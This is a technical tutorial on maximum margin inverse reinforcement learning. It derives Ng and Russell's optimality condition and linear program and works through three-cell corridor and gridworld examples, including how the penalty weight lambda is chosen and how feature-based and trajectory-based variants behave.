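# Maximum margin inverse reinforcement learning and its behaviour in gridworlds

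## Markov decision processes, gridworlds and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent, called the expert. A reward function assigns each situation a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies this function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Many different reward functions usually explain the same behaviour equally well, so an IRL method needs a further rule for choosing one. Maximum margin methods, which began with Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), choose the reward function under which the expert's choices beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

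The inverse problem arises in different fields. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions examples from health economics and engineering. Health economists have a log of physicians' treatment decisions and want to infer how the physicians traded off risk and benefit. Engineers watch expert pilots fly a helicopter and want to infer a reward from which a machine could learn to do the same. In both cases, the data contain situations and actions but no rewards.

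### Why infer a reward instead of copying the actions

A learner can instead copy the expert directly, treating each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as the correct output, and fitting a function from one to the other. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this approach as simple but fragile, because the recorded data cover few situations and this problem gets worse when conditions change.

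Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. His central argument, as reported in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), is that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a copied policy useless. The expert's preferences stay the same, so a learner that knows them can work out new behaviour for the new environment. Ng and Russell put the point more strongly, calling the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

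Inferring a reward is also useful for tasks like driving, where people weigh many considerations at once and would struggle to write down the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) addresses this case. Sometimes the reward itself is the object of interest. Course slides from McGill University (2024) give the examples of bee foraging and birdsong, where a biologist wants to know what the animal is trying to achieve rather than to train a robot.

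However, the transfer argument holds only if the inferred reward is right about situations the expert never met, and the expert's demonstrations provide the least evidence about those situations.

### The Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work models the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward $R$. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ in its current state $s$, collects a reward and moves to the next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. Some authors define the reward on state-action pairs, $R(s,a)$, but the formulas just below use the simpler case where it depends on the state alone, $R(s)$.

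Discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in this example.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy names one action $\pi(s)$ for each state, and a stochastic policy gives each action a probability $\pi(a|s)$. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward from there on,

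$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

Putting the policy's own action into the last formula gives the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of its successors. There is one such equation per state. Written together, with $V$ and $R$ as vectors and $P_\pi$ as the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, they read $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, and so

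$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R.$$

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, build on this form and note that the inverse always exists because $\gamma < 1$. Each row of $P_\pi$ is a set of probabilities, so multiplying a vector by $P_\pi$ averages its entries and cannot increase their largest absolute value. Multiplying by $\gamma$ then shrinks that value, so no nonzero vector $v$ can satisfy $v = \gamma P_\pi v$, as some vector would if the inverse did not exist.

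A corridor of three cells is enough to see the formula at work. Number the cells 1 to 3 from left to right, allow the moves left and right, and let a move into an end wall leave the agent where it stands. Cell 3 has reward 1, the other two have 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. For the policy "always right",

$$P_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0.9&8.1\\0&1&9\\0&0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

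Multiplying the second matrix by $R = (0,0,1)$ gives values of 8.1, 9 and 10 for the three cells. In cell 2, the action value of right is 9, while the action value of left is $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$, the value of moving left once and always moving right after that.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state the textbook result that every finite discounted MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so a single policy can be best from every starting state. The usual proof works by policy improvement, an argument that *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) extends to agents that observe their state only partially. Suppose a policy chooses randomly between two actions in some state. Its value there is an average of the two action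 values, so always taking the better action cannot lower it. The switch cannot lower the value of any other state either, because it affects the others only through later visits to this one. Making this change in every state turns a stochastic policy into a deterministic one that is at least as good everywhere. Since there are only finitely many deterministic policies, repeated strict improvements must end at a policy that no change of action can improve in any state.

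### Occupancy measures and why return is linear in them

The entries of the inverse matrix above are expected discounted numbers of visits. The top row, (1, 0.9, 8.1), gives the visits to each cell by an agent that starts in cell 1. The agent is in cell 1 at the start, with weight 1, in cell 2 one step later, with weight 0.9, and in cell 3 from then on, with a total weight of 8.1.

The occupancy measure of a policy records the same thing for state-action pairs, from a given distribution of starting states:

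$$m^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

Its entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves by swapping the order of the sums. At every step the probabilities over all pairs total 1, so only the discounts remain. In the corridor, the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10. Chi and colleagues, like many others, multiply the entries by $1-\gamma$ to make them a probability distribution. Either convention works if used consistently, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ switching between them changes every return and every gap between returns by a factor of ten.

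The return of a policy, meaning its expected discounted reward from the starting distribution, is then a plain weighted sum:

$$\text{return}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} m^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

So return is linear in the occupancy measure, though not in the policy's action probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to write planning as a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are the entries of $m$, which must be nonnegative. The discounted visits to each state must also equal its starting probability plus $\gamma$ times the flow that arrives from all states, including itself. Any $m$ that meets these constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy, and one that maximises return is the occupancy measure of an optimal policy.

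For the inverse problem the formula is more useful read from the other side, with the occupancies fixed and the reward unknown. The gap between the expert's return and that of some rival policy is

$$\sum_{s,a} \big(m^E(s,a) - m^\pi(s,a)\big) R(s,a),$$

which is linear in $R$. The demand that the expert do at least as well as the rival is therefore a single linear inequality on the reward. Take the corridor again, with the expert starting in cell 2 and going right. Its discounted visits are 1 to cell 2 and 9 to cell 3, against 1 to cell 2 and 9 to cell 1 for a rival that always goes left. The expert beats or ties this rival exactly when $R(3) \ge R(1)$. Costs add up along a path in the same way as rewards, which is what makes constrained MDPs (MDPs with upper limits on expected total costs) tractable too.

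### Features

A reward with a separate number for every state is unwieldy in a large problem and doesn't generalise to states missing from the record. The reward is therefore usually assumed to be a weighted sum $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$ of a short list of features $\phi(s) = (\phi_1(s), \dots, \phi_k(s))$ that describe each state. The inverse problem is then to find the $k$ weights. For example, *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013) describes the reward in a 32 by 32 grid with 64 features instead of 1,024 separate numbers: the two coordinates of the cell, and 62 binary features that indicate whether a coordinate is below some value.

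The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted sums of the features along its path,

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big],$$

and the return of the policy is $w^\top \mu(\pi)$. This is the linearity of the previous section in a compressed form. With one indicator feature per state, $\mu(\pi)$ is just the occupancy measure summed over actions. With fewer features, two policies that visit different states can have the same $\mu$, and then no choice of weights separates them. Abbeel and Ng assume that the features are known in advance. That is a substantial assumption, because a consideration that mattered to the expert and has no feature cannot appear in the answer.

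### Gridworlds

A gridworld is an MDP whose states are the cells of a grid and whose actions are moves between neighbouring cells. The corridor is a gridworld with one row. Most gridworlds have four moves, and many add a fifth action, staying put. A move into an outer wall or an obstacle leaves the agent in its cell. Often one cell is an absorbing goal, which the agent never leaves. Programs number the cells row by row to put the states in a list. In econirl's *Gridworld navigation*, a page of software documentation, a cell's number is its row times the grid width plus its column, counting from zero.

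Many gridworlds also have slipping, a fixed chance that a random move replaces the intended one. Zhu and colleagues use a 16 by 16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random draw among all five. The draw can return the intended move, so away from the walls that move succeeds 92% of the time and each of the others happens 2% of the time. The 32 by 32 grid above has a slip chance of 0.3. With five actions and a slip chance of 0.3, the intended move succeeds 76% of the time if the draw includes it and 70% if it doesn't.

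Slipping changes the values but not the reward. If the corridor agent slips 20% of the time, moving left or right with equal probability when it does, the values under "always right" drop from 8.1, 9 and 10 to about 7.1, 8.0 and 9.0. Slipping also sends the agent to places it would otherwise avoid. An expert that starts in cell 2 never visits cell 1 without slipping, but a slip sometimes takes it there. A learner that had only copied the expert's actions from runs without slipping would have no recorded action for that cell.

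Gridworlds suit IRL research for two reasons. The first is that a computer can solve them exactly. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation with the best action in each state, shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$ on every sweep, as Chi and colleagues show. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 66 sweeps cut it a thousandfold. Zhu and colleagues solved their whole inverse problem on 256 cells in 1.65 seconds. When a recovered reward leads to bad behaviour in a gridworld, the experimenter can therefore attribute it to the reward rather than to a planner that stopped too early.

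The other reason is that the experimenter knows the true reward. The experimenter invents a reward, computes the optimal policy, gives the algorithm only that policy, and draws the recovered reward as a shaded map beside the true one. Zhu and colleagues did this and found a cosine similarity of 0.85 between the two maps (1 would mean the same pattern up to scale). The optimal actions under the two rewards agreed in 94% of cells and differed in about 15 cells.

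Arora and Doshi warn against relying too heavily on either the numerical difference between rewards or the number of matching actions. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the optimal policies, so two rewards with very different values can be equivalent in practice. A high number of matching actions can hide a serious failure, since a single wrong action in a crucial cell may ruin the task. They prefer to compare the values of the learned policy and the expert's policy under the true reward. All of these checks require the true reward, which is almost never available outside a gridworld.

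### The statement of the problem

The inverse problem is to find a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, given that behaviour and the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an MDP. Such a reward is consistent with the expert. The behaviour may come as a complete policy, with an action for every state, or as trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

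Trajectories constrain the reward much less. Suppose we only observe an expert that starts in cell 2 of the corridor, goes right and stays in cell 3. The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0.95, 0, 1) are both consistent with this, but they differ on the optimal behaviour in cell 1, which the expert never enters. It is optimal to go right from there under the first reward, but under the second it is optimal to push against the left wall forever, which has a value of 9.5, compared with 9.05 for walking to cell 3.

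*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy in any MDP is optimal under some reward, so a consistent reward always exists. It also proves that for any deterministic policy, some reward makes it the only optimal one. A reward of 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others is enough in both cases. Rewards that depend only on the state cannot always make a deterministic policy the only optimal one. In the top left corner of a grid, for example, moving up and moving left both leave the agent in place, so they have the same value under any reward on cells.

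The inverse problem has too many solutions. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) works out the full set for a small gridworld with white and shaded cells, where the reward has just two weights, $w_0$ for white and $w_1$ for shaded. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the expert's policy is optimal exactly when $w_0 \le 0$ and $w_1 \le 2.539\,w_0$. White cells therefore carry a penalty, possibly zero, and the penalty for shaded cells is at least 2.539 times as large. This is informative about the expert's preferences, but the solutions still form an infinite wedge, whose tip is the point where both weights are zero.

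The zero reward is consistent with every expert in every MDP, because all policies earn zero and so all are optimal. Any other constant reward $c$ is also consistent when the process never ends, since every policy earns $c/(1-\gamma)$. This can fail when episodes end, because a positive constant favours policies that delay the end. Consistency alone therefore cannot rule out a reward that contains no information about the expert, so Ng and Russell introduced the margin as an additional criterion.

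## Ng and Russell's optimality condition and the margin that selects a reward

Ng and Russell prove a condition that describes every reward consistent with the expert, then add a rule for choosing one reward from that set. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents this rule as a set of "natural heuristics".

### Deriving the condition

Suppose that we know the expert's action in every state, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and that the reward depends only on the state. We call the expert's action $a_1$ in every state. As Zhu and colleagues explain, this loses no generality, because we can relabel the actions separately in each state. Row $i$ of the matrix $P_{a_1}$ holds the transition probabilities of the expert's action in state $i$, and every other matrix $P_a$ holds those of one alternative action in each state.

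The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any state would improve on it. For every state $s$ and every other action $a$, this requires $Q^\pi(s,a_1) \ge Q^\pi(s,a)$, or written out,

$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a_1)\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

The agent collects $R(s)$ whichever action it takes, so Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drops that term from both sides. The positive factor $\gamma$ cancels too. The remaining inequality compares only the places to which the two actions lead. With one row per state, it reads $P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V$, where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every row. The values $V$ depend on the unknown reward through the formula $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, and substituting it gives Ng and Russell's condition:

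$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every } a \neq a_1.$$

Every step also works in reverse, so the expert's policy is optimal exactly when the reward meets the condition. Everything to the left of $R$ is known, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities on the reward, one for each pair of a state and an alternative action. A 16 by 16 grid with five actions has 1,024 of them.

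In the corridor from the previous section, the expert always goes right, the only alternative is left, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The product of the two matrices is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1&1&0\\-1&0&1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&0.9&8.1\\0&1&9\\0&0&10\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1&0.1&0.9\\-1&-0.9&1.9\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of the result are differences in discounted visits. Take the middle row, for an agent in cell 2. If the agent goes right, it spends all its time from the next step on in cell 3, for a total of 10 discounted visits. If it goes left once and then follows the expert, it makes 1 visit to cell 1, 0.9 to cell 2 and 8.1 to cell 3. Subtracting gives $(-1, -0.9, 1.9)$. The three conditions on the reward are

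$$-R_1 + 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3 \ge 0, \qquad -R_1 - 0.9R_2 + 1.9R_3 \ge 0, \qquad R_3 - R_2 \ge 0.$$

### The cone of consistent rewards

Each inequality restricts the rewards to one side of a plane through the origin, and the consistent rewards satisfy all the inequalities. They form a convex cone, so any positive multiple of a consistent reward is also consistent, and so is the sum of any two. The zero reward is always in the cone because it satisfies every inequality with equality.

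The corridor's second condition is the sum of the other two, so two planes bound its cone. They form a wedge whose edge is the line of constant rewards $(c,c,c)$. The wedge is wide enough that, with $R_2 = 0$ and $R_3 = 1$, the reward of cell 1 can be any number up to 0.9. But knowing the full policy rules out the reward (0.95, 0, 1), which was consistent with a trajectory that never entered cell 1.

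Fixing the scale of the rewards removes only some of the useless ones. Kim and colleagues describe a similar cone in terms of occupancy measures, and keep only the rewards whose entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. This excludes the zero reward, but still allows a reward that gives every state-action pair the same positive value. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one, which turns every $\ge$ into $>$, doesn't help much either. Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, that rewards arbitrarily close to zero remain. In the corridor, for example, (0, 0, 0.001) satisfies all three strict inequalities.

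For some policies, the cone contains only constant rewards. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each row of the matrix above as a point in space. A consistent reward then corresponds to a plane through the origin with all the points on one side of it or on the plane itself. If some plane leaves every point strictly on one side, there is a reward under which the expert's policy is the only optimal one. If every such plane touches at least one point, the expert's action at best ties with an alternative somewhere. If the points surround the origin, Komanduru and Honorio conclude that only the zero reward is consistent. However, constant rewards are consistent in every MDP of this kind, so the conclusion should be that only constant rewards are consistent.

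This can happen in the corridor if the expert goes right from cell 1, left from cell 2 and right from cell 3. It then either alternates between cells 1 and 2 forever or stays in cell 3. For this policy to be optimal, cell 2's value must be at least cell 1's, cell 1's at least cell 3's, and cell 3's at least cell 2's. All three values must therefore be equal, which requires a constant reward.

### The linear program

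To choose from the cone, Ng and Russell solve the following problem:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise} \quad & \sum_{i} \min_{a \neq a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda \sum_i |R_i| \\ \text{subject to} \quad & (P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \ \text{ for every } a \neq a_1, \\ & |R_i| \le R_{\max} \ \text{ for every state } i. \end{aligned}$$

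Here $P_a(i)$ is row $i$ of $P_a$. The first sum is the margin, which adds up the gaps between the expert's action and the best alternative over all states. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) describes the aim as making a one-step deviation from the expert's policy reduce the expected return as much as possible. The agent deviates once and then goes back to the expert's policy, so a gap in this program is much smaller than the gap between the expert and a rival policy that deviates forever. In the corridor with reward (0, 0, 1), going left once from cell 2 lowers the return by 1.71, while always going left lowers it by 9.

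The gaps in the formula are action-value differences divided by $\gamma$, so the entry for cell 2 under this reward is 1.9 instead of 1.71. Arora and Doshi describe the objective in terms of values directly. The two versions give the same rewards when $\lambda$ in the first is 1/0.9 times $\lambda$ in the second.

Without the bound $R_{\max}$, the problem could have no solution. Doubling a reward that has a positive margin also doubles the margin, so the margin could grow without limit. Parr (2024) adds the bound in his lecture slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior*, for this reason.

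The penalty $\lambda \sum_i |R_i|$ favours simple rewards. Each unit of $|R_i|$ lowers the objective by $\lambda$ in any state, so the solver assigns reward only where a unit adds more than $\lambda$ to the margin and leaves the other states at zero. A penalty on squares would tend to leave many small nonzero entries because it barely penalises them. With any positive $\lambda$, the penalty also rules out nonzero constant rewards, which lower the objective without adding to the margin.

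The consistency conditions are still needed as constraints because the margin is a sum over states. Without them, the solver could return a reward that makes the expert's action worse than an alternative in one state, if that allowed larger gaps in other states.

Minima and absolute values aren't linear, but a standard trick makes the problem linear. For the minimum, Zhu and colleagues add an unknown $t_i$ for each state and require it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps. Since the program maximises the sum of the $t_i$, each one rises until it equals the smallest gap. Similarly, for the absolute values, an unknown $u_i$ must be at least $R_i$ and at least $-R_i$, and the penalty pushes it down to $|R_i|$. The trick depends on the direction of the objective. If the program maximised the largest gap in each state, $t_i$ would have to be at least as large as every gap, so it could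 rise without limit, and the problem would no longer be convex.

Linearity is useful in practice because a solver finds a global optimum instead of a merely local one. Zhu and colleagues stress this for neuroscience and psychology, where researchers base later analyses and experiments on the inferred reward and need it to be reproducible. Their version has $2nk$ inequalities for $n$ states and $k$ actions, or 2,560 for the 16 by 16 grid, not counting the absolute values, which their software handles automatically. The zero reward meets all the constraints, so the program always has a solution, though possibly a useless one. For the strange expert above, every gap is zero, so any positive $\lambda$ makes the program return the zero reward.

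### Solving the corridor

The expert that always goes right gives more informative results. Adding the left sides of its three conditions gives the summed margin

$$-2R_1 - 1.8R_2 + 3.8R_3.$$

There is only one alternative to going right, so no minimum remains in the formula. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the program reduces to a separate decision for each cell. Raising $R_3$ to 1 adds 3.8 to the margin and costs $\lambda$. Lowering $R_1$ to −1 adds 2 and lowering $R_2$ to −1 adds 1.8, each at the same cost. The solver makes each change as long as it adds more than it costs:

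| $\lambda$ | Recovered reward | Gaps in cells 1, 2 and 3 | Summed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1.8, 3.8, 2 | 7.6 |
| 1.8 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.9, 2.9, 1 | 5.8 |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.9, 1.9, 1 | 3.8 |
| above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

None of the gaps is negative, so the consistency conditions are always satisfied here. The solution isn't unique at the three boundary values of $\lambda$. At exactly 1.8, for example, any $R_2$ between −1 and 0 is optimal.

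The corridor's designer used the reward (0, 0, 1), so the program recovers the true reward for any $\lambda$ between 2 and 3.8. The reward in the first row of the table, (−1, −1, 1), is equivalent to the true one, since adding 1 to every entry and halving the result gives (0, 0, 1). The reward (−1, 0, 1) is not equivalent, because it places cell 2 halfway between the other two, while the designer gave cells 1 and 2 the same reward. All three rewards make "always right" optimal, so the difference doesn't show in the agent's behaviour until the environment changes. If someone walled off cell 3, an agent with the reward (−1, 0, 1) would go to cell 2 and stay there, while an agent with the true reward would have no preference between cells 1 and 2.

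So raising $\lambda$ doesn't move the recovered reward steadily toward or away from the true one. In this small example, the recovered reward is first equivalent to the true reward, then not equivalent, then identical to it, and finally zero.

### Choosing λ just before the collapse

The sudden drop to zero at 3.8 is a general feature of the program. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies its margin and its penalty by the same number. If a reward's margin exceeds its penalty, scaling that reward up improves the objective until an entry hits the bound. If no reward has this property, zero is optimal, and nonzero rewards can tie with it only at the critical value. This also explains why, as Zhu and colleagues observed, $R_{\max}$ sets the size of the recovered reward but doesn't affect which entries are nonzero.

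Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell noticed this transition and therefore advised choosing a $\lambda$ just below the point where the reward collapses. The recovered reward is then the simplest one that still separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. For the corridor, a $\lambda$ slightly below 3.8 recovers the correct reward, (0, 0, 1).

Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a $\lambda$ large enough to cause the collapse. When each state has a single alternative, as in the corridor, this $\lambda$ is the largest absolute coefficient in the summed margin, which is 3.8. With several alternatives per state, the margin has many possible slopes at zero, and the formula takes the slope whose largest absolute coefficient is smallest. The formula leaves out the consistency conditions, which can make the collapse happen at a smaller $\lambda$. In practice, they find the collapse point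 by bisection: they solve the problem for the $\lambda$ in the middle of an interval, discard the upper half if the optimal value is zero and the lower half if it isn't, and repeat until the interval is short enough. Their published code for this search also requires all rewards to be nonnegative. In the corridor, that restriction alone would produce (0, 0, 1) for every $\lambda$ below 3.8.

A good value of $\lambda$ for one problem is a poor guide to a good value for another. Suppose we give the corridor agent a third action, staying put. The expert never needs it, but it is a closer alternative to the expert's action than going left. In cell 3 it has the same effect as pushing against the wall, so the gap there is now zero under any reward. The critical value of $\lambda$, where the collapse occurs, drops from 3.8 to 1.9. If the original corridor agent slips 20% of the time, as in the previous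 section, the critical value is about 3.1. We therefore have to find it again after any change to the actions or the transitions.

The advice also has a drawback, which doesn't show up in the corridor because the true reward there is as sparse as possible. Suppose that cell 1 contains a hazard and the designer's reward was (−1, 0, 1). The expert would still always go right, so the program would receive the same input, and a $\lambda$ just below 3.8 would still return (0, 0, 1), which omits the hazard. Only a $\lambda$ in the narrow range from 1.8 to 2 would return the right reward, and the expert's behaviour gives no reason to choose that range.

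### Why the objective is a heuristic

The consistency condition follows from the definition of an optimal policy, but the objective has no comparable derivation. Ng and Russell don't claim that real experts tend to have rewards with wide margins or few nonzero entries. Komanduru and Honorio describe both preferences as choices made to single out one solution, and The Gradient mentions that Ng and Russell allowed for other useful criteria.

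Martin, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls small rewards more natural, which is a plausible motive for preferring them. But a simple reward can be hard to learn from. In a large maze with a reward only at the exit, a reinforcement learner gets no information until it happens to reach the exit. Vaidyanath writes that Ng and Russell left the search for rewards that are easy to learn from to future work.

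Ng and Russell chose a margin that counts every state equally, including states the expert almost never enters, and compares the expert's action only with the best alternative. Parr's slides and *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) instead add up the gaps to all the alternatives. If the expert's action ties with the best alternative, this sum still grows when a bad action is made worse, while Ng and Russell's minimum stays at zero.

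A larger change is to use the smallest gap instead of the sum. Komanduru and Honorio require every gap to be at least 1 and look for the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values that achieves this. On the corridor, their method returns (−0.1, 0, 1), with gaps of 1, 2 and 1. Cell 1 gets a slight penalty because going right from it had a gap of only 0.9 under (0, 0, 1), the smallest of the three. So the two methods give cell 1 different rewards even with complete and perfect data, and the expert's behaviour can't show which is right.

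Komanduru and Honorio argue that their version copes better with errors in the transition probabilities. They generated thirty random MDPs with five states and five actions, and thirty more with seven of each. They estimated the transitions from samples, ran both methods on the same estimates, and checked whether the expert's policy was optimal under the recovered reward and the true transitions. With enough samples, their method succeeded in almost all trials, while Ng and Russell's program succeeded in far fewer. Ng and Russell's program probably did worse because it maximises a sum, which can leave some gaps at exactly zero, and a small error in the estimates can then make one of them negative.

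The comparison supports the narrower claim about estimation errors, but it is weaker evidence about gridworlds. Komanduru and Honorio used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.1$, at which an agent hardly looks beyond the next step. Their guarantee requires many more samples as $\gamma$ rises. For five states and the same narrowest gap, it requires about 70,000 times as many at $\gamma = 0.9$ as at $\gamma = 0.1$. They also tested only MDPs in which some reward makes the expert's action strictly better than every alternative in every state. Many gridworlds don't meet this condition, because of the tied moves in their corners.

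Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more recent variant that also fixes the desired gap at 1, but lets the expert fall short of it with a penalty. The program solves for the state values and reward weights together, using linear Bellman equations to connect them, so it needs no matrix inverse.

### Large state spaces

A table with one reward per state is impossible when there are infinitely many states. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore assumes a reward that is linear in known features and searches for the weights $w_j$. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) reports their argument that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, because the features can be nonlinear functions of the state.

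The inequalities stay linear under this assumption. Let $V_j$ be the value function of the expert's policy if feature $j$ alone were the reward. The value under the full reward is then $\sum_j w_j V_j$, and the condition in state $s$ becomes

$$\sum_j w_j \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[V_j(s') \,\big|\, s, a_1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_j(s') \,\big|\, s, a\big] \Big) \ge 0.$$

There are only a few unknowns now, but still infinitely many inequalities, one for each state and alternative action. Ng and Russell check only a large finite sample of states, so the condition may not hold at the others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) instead represents the reward and the transition probabilities by infinite lists of coefficients and derives a version of Ng and Russell's condition with infinite matrices. It then keeps only the first $k$ rows and columns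 so that a computer can handle the matrices.

Features bring another difficulty. There may be no choice of weights, apart from useless ones, under which the expert is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore turn the hard constraints into a penalty. Each gap $x$ enters the objective as

$$p(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0, \\ 2x & \text{if } x < 0, \end{cases}$$

so a violated condition counts twice as heavily as a satisfied one of the same size. The program maximises the sum, over the sampled states, of $p$ applied to the smallest gap, with a bound on the weights in place of $R_{\max}$. Since $p(x)$ is the smaller of $x$ and $2x$, the trick for minima works here as well and the problem remains a linear program.

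The corridor illustrates the penalty's effect. Suppose the only feature is whether a cell is at an end of the corridor, so the reward must have the form $(w, 0, w)$ with $w$ between −1 and 1. The three gaps are $-0.1w$, $0.9w$ and $w$. A positive $w$ violates the condition in cell 1 and a negative $w$ violates it in the other two, so hard constraints would force $w$ to zero. With the penalty, $w = 1$ gives the highest possible score, $2 \times (-0.1) + 0.9 + 1 = 1.7$, so the program returns the reward $(1, 0, 1)$.

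This reward correctly reflects the expert's preference for cell 3 over cell 2, but an agent that optimised it from cell 1 would do the opposite of what the expert does, because pushing against the left wall forever is worth 10 and walking to cell 3 is worth 9.1. Doubling the penalty for violations didn't prevent this, and the factor would have to exceed 19 before a zero reward became the better answer. With the original constraints, a poor set of features would have produced a zero reward, but here the program returns a reward that looks reasonable, so a user of this version should check which conditions the solution violates.

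### Sampled trajectories

The third algorithm is for the case where we have only recordings of the expert's behaviour, not the policy itself. It keeps the linear reward but compares the expert with other complete policies, using only the value of the starting state $s_0$, rather than comparing actions state by state. A single starting state is enough because, as Vaidyanath notes, we can handle several by adding an artificial state that leads to each of them with the right probability.

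Averaging the discounted feature sums over the recordings gives an estimate of the expert's feature expectations. This also gives an estimate of the expert's value, $\hat V^{E}(s_0)$, which is linear in the weights. The algorithm then proceeds as follows.

1. Start with one random policy as the first rival, and estimate its feature sums by simulating it.
2. Find the weights that maximise $\sum_i p\big(\hat V^{E}(s_0) - \hat V^{\pi_i}(s_0)\big)$ over all the rivals $\pi_i$ so far, where $E$ stands for the expert. The function $p$ is the same as before, so a rival that beats the expert costs double.
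3. Use reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy for the resulting reward.
4. Add this policy to the rivals and go back to step 2.

Each new rival is the policy that collects the most reward under the current reward function. If that function is wrong in a way that matters from $s_0$, the rival will collect more reward than the expert, and the next linear program has to account for it. Neither Vaidyanath nor The Gradient gives a precise stopping rule. Vaidyanath suggests continuing until the result is satisfactory, and The Gradient's description ends after a large number of rounds.

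The algorithm needs a simulator that can run any policy and a method that finds an optimal policy for any reward, but it doesn't need the transition matrices. Running that method in every round takes a lot of computation in a large problem. Parr considers the algorithm an important first step, but not very practical or efficient. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning is also based on comparing complete policies through their feature sums.

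We can follow the loop by hand in the corridor. Suppose the expert starts in cell 2 and goes right, each cell has its own feature, and the weights lie between −1 and 1. If the first random policy is "always left", the rival from the previous section, the program maximises $-9R_1 + 9R_3$ by setting $R_1 = -1$ and $R_3 = 1$. Both policies visit cell 2 exactly once, so $R_2$ does not affect the objective and the solver can return any value for it. If it returns 0, the best policy from cell 2 is to go right forever, which is what the expert does. Adding this policy as a rival contributes a difference of zero for any weights, so further rounds cannot change anything.

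After one round, the loop has found a reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour from cell 2, but the solver set $R_2$ arbitrarily. In the full-policy program, the expert's action in cell 3 would have ruled out any $R_2$ above $R_3$, and the margin and $\lambda$ would then have determined the rest. The loop has no $\lambda$, and its penalty of −1 on cell 1 comes from a comparison with one randomly chosen policy.

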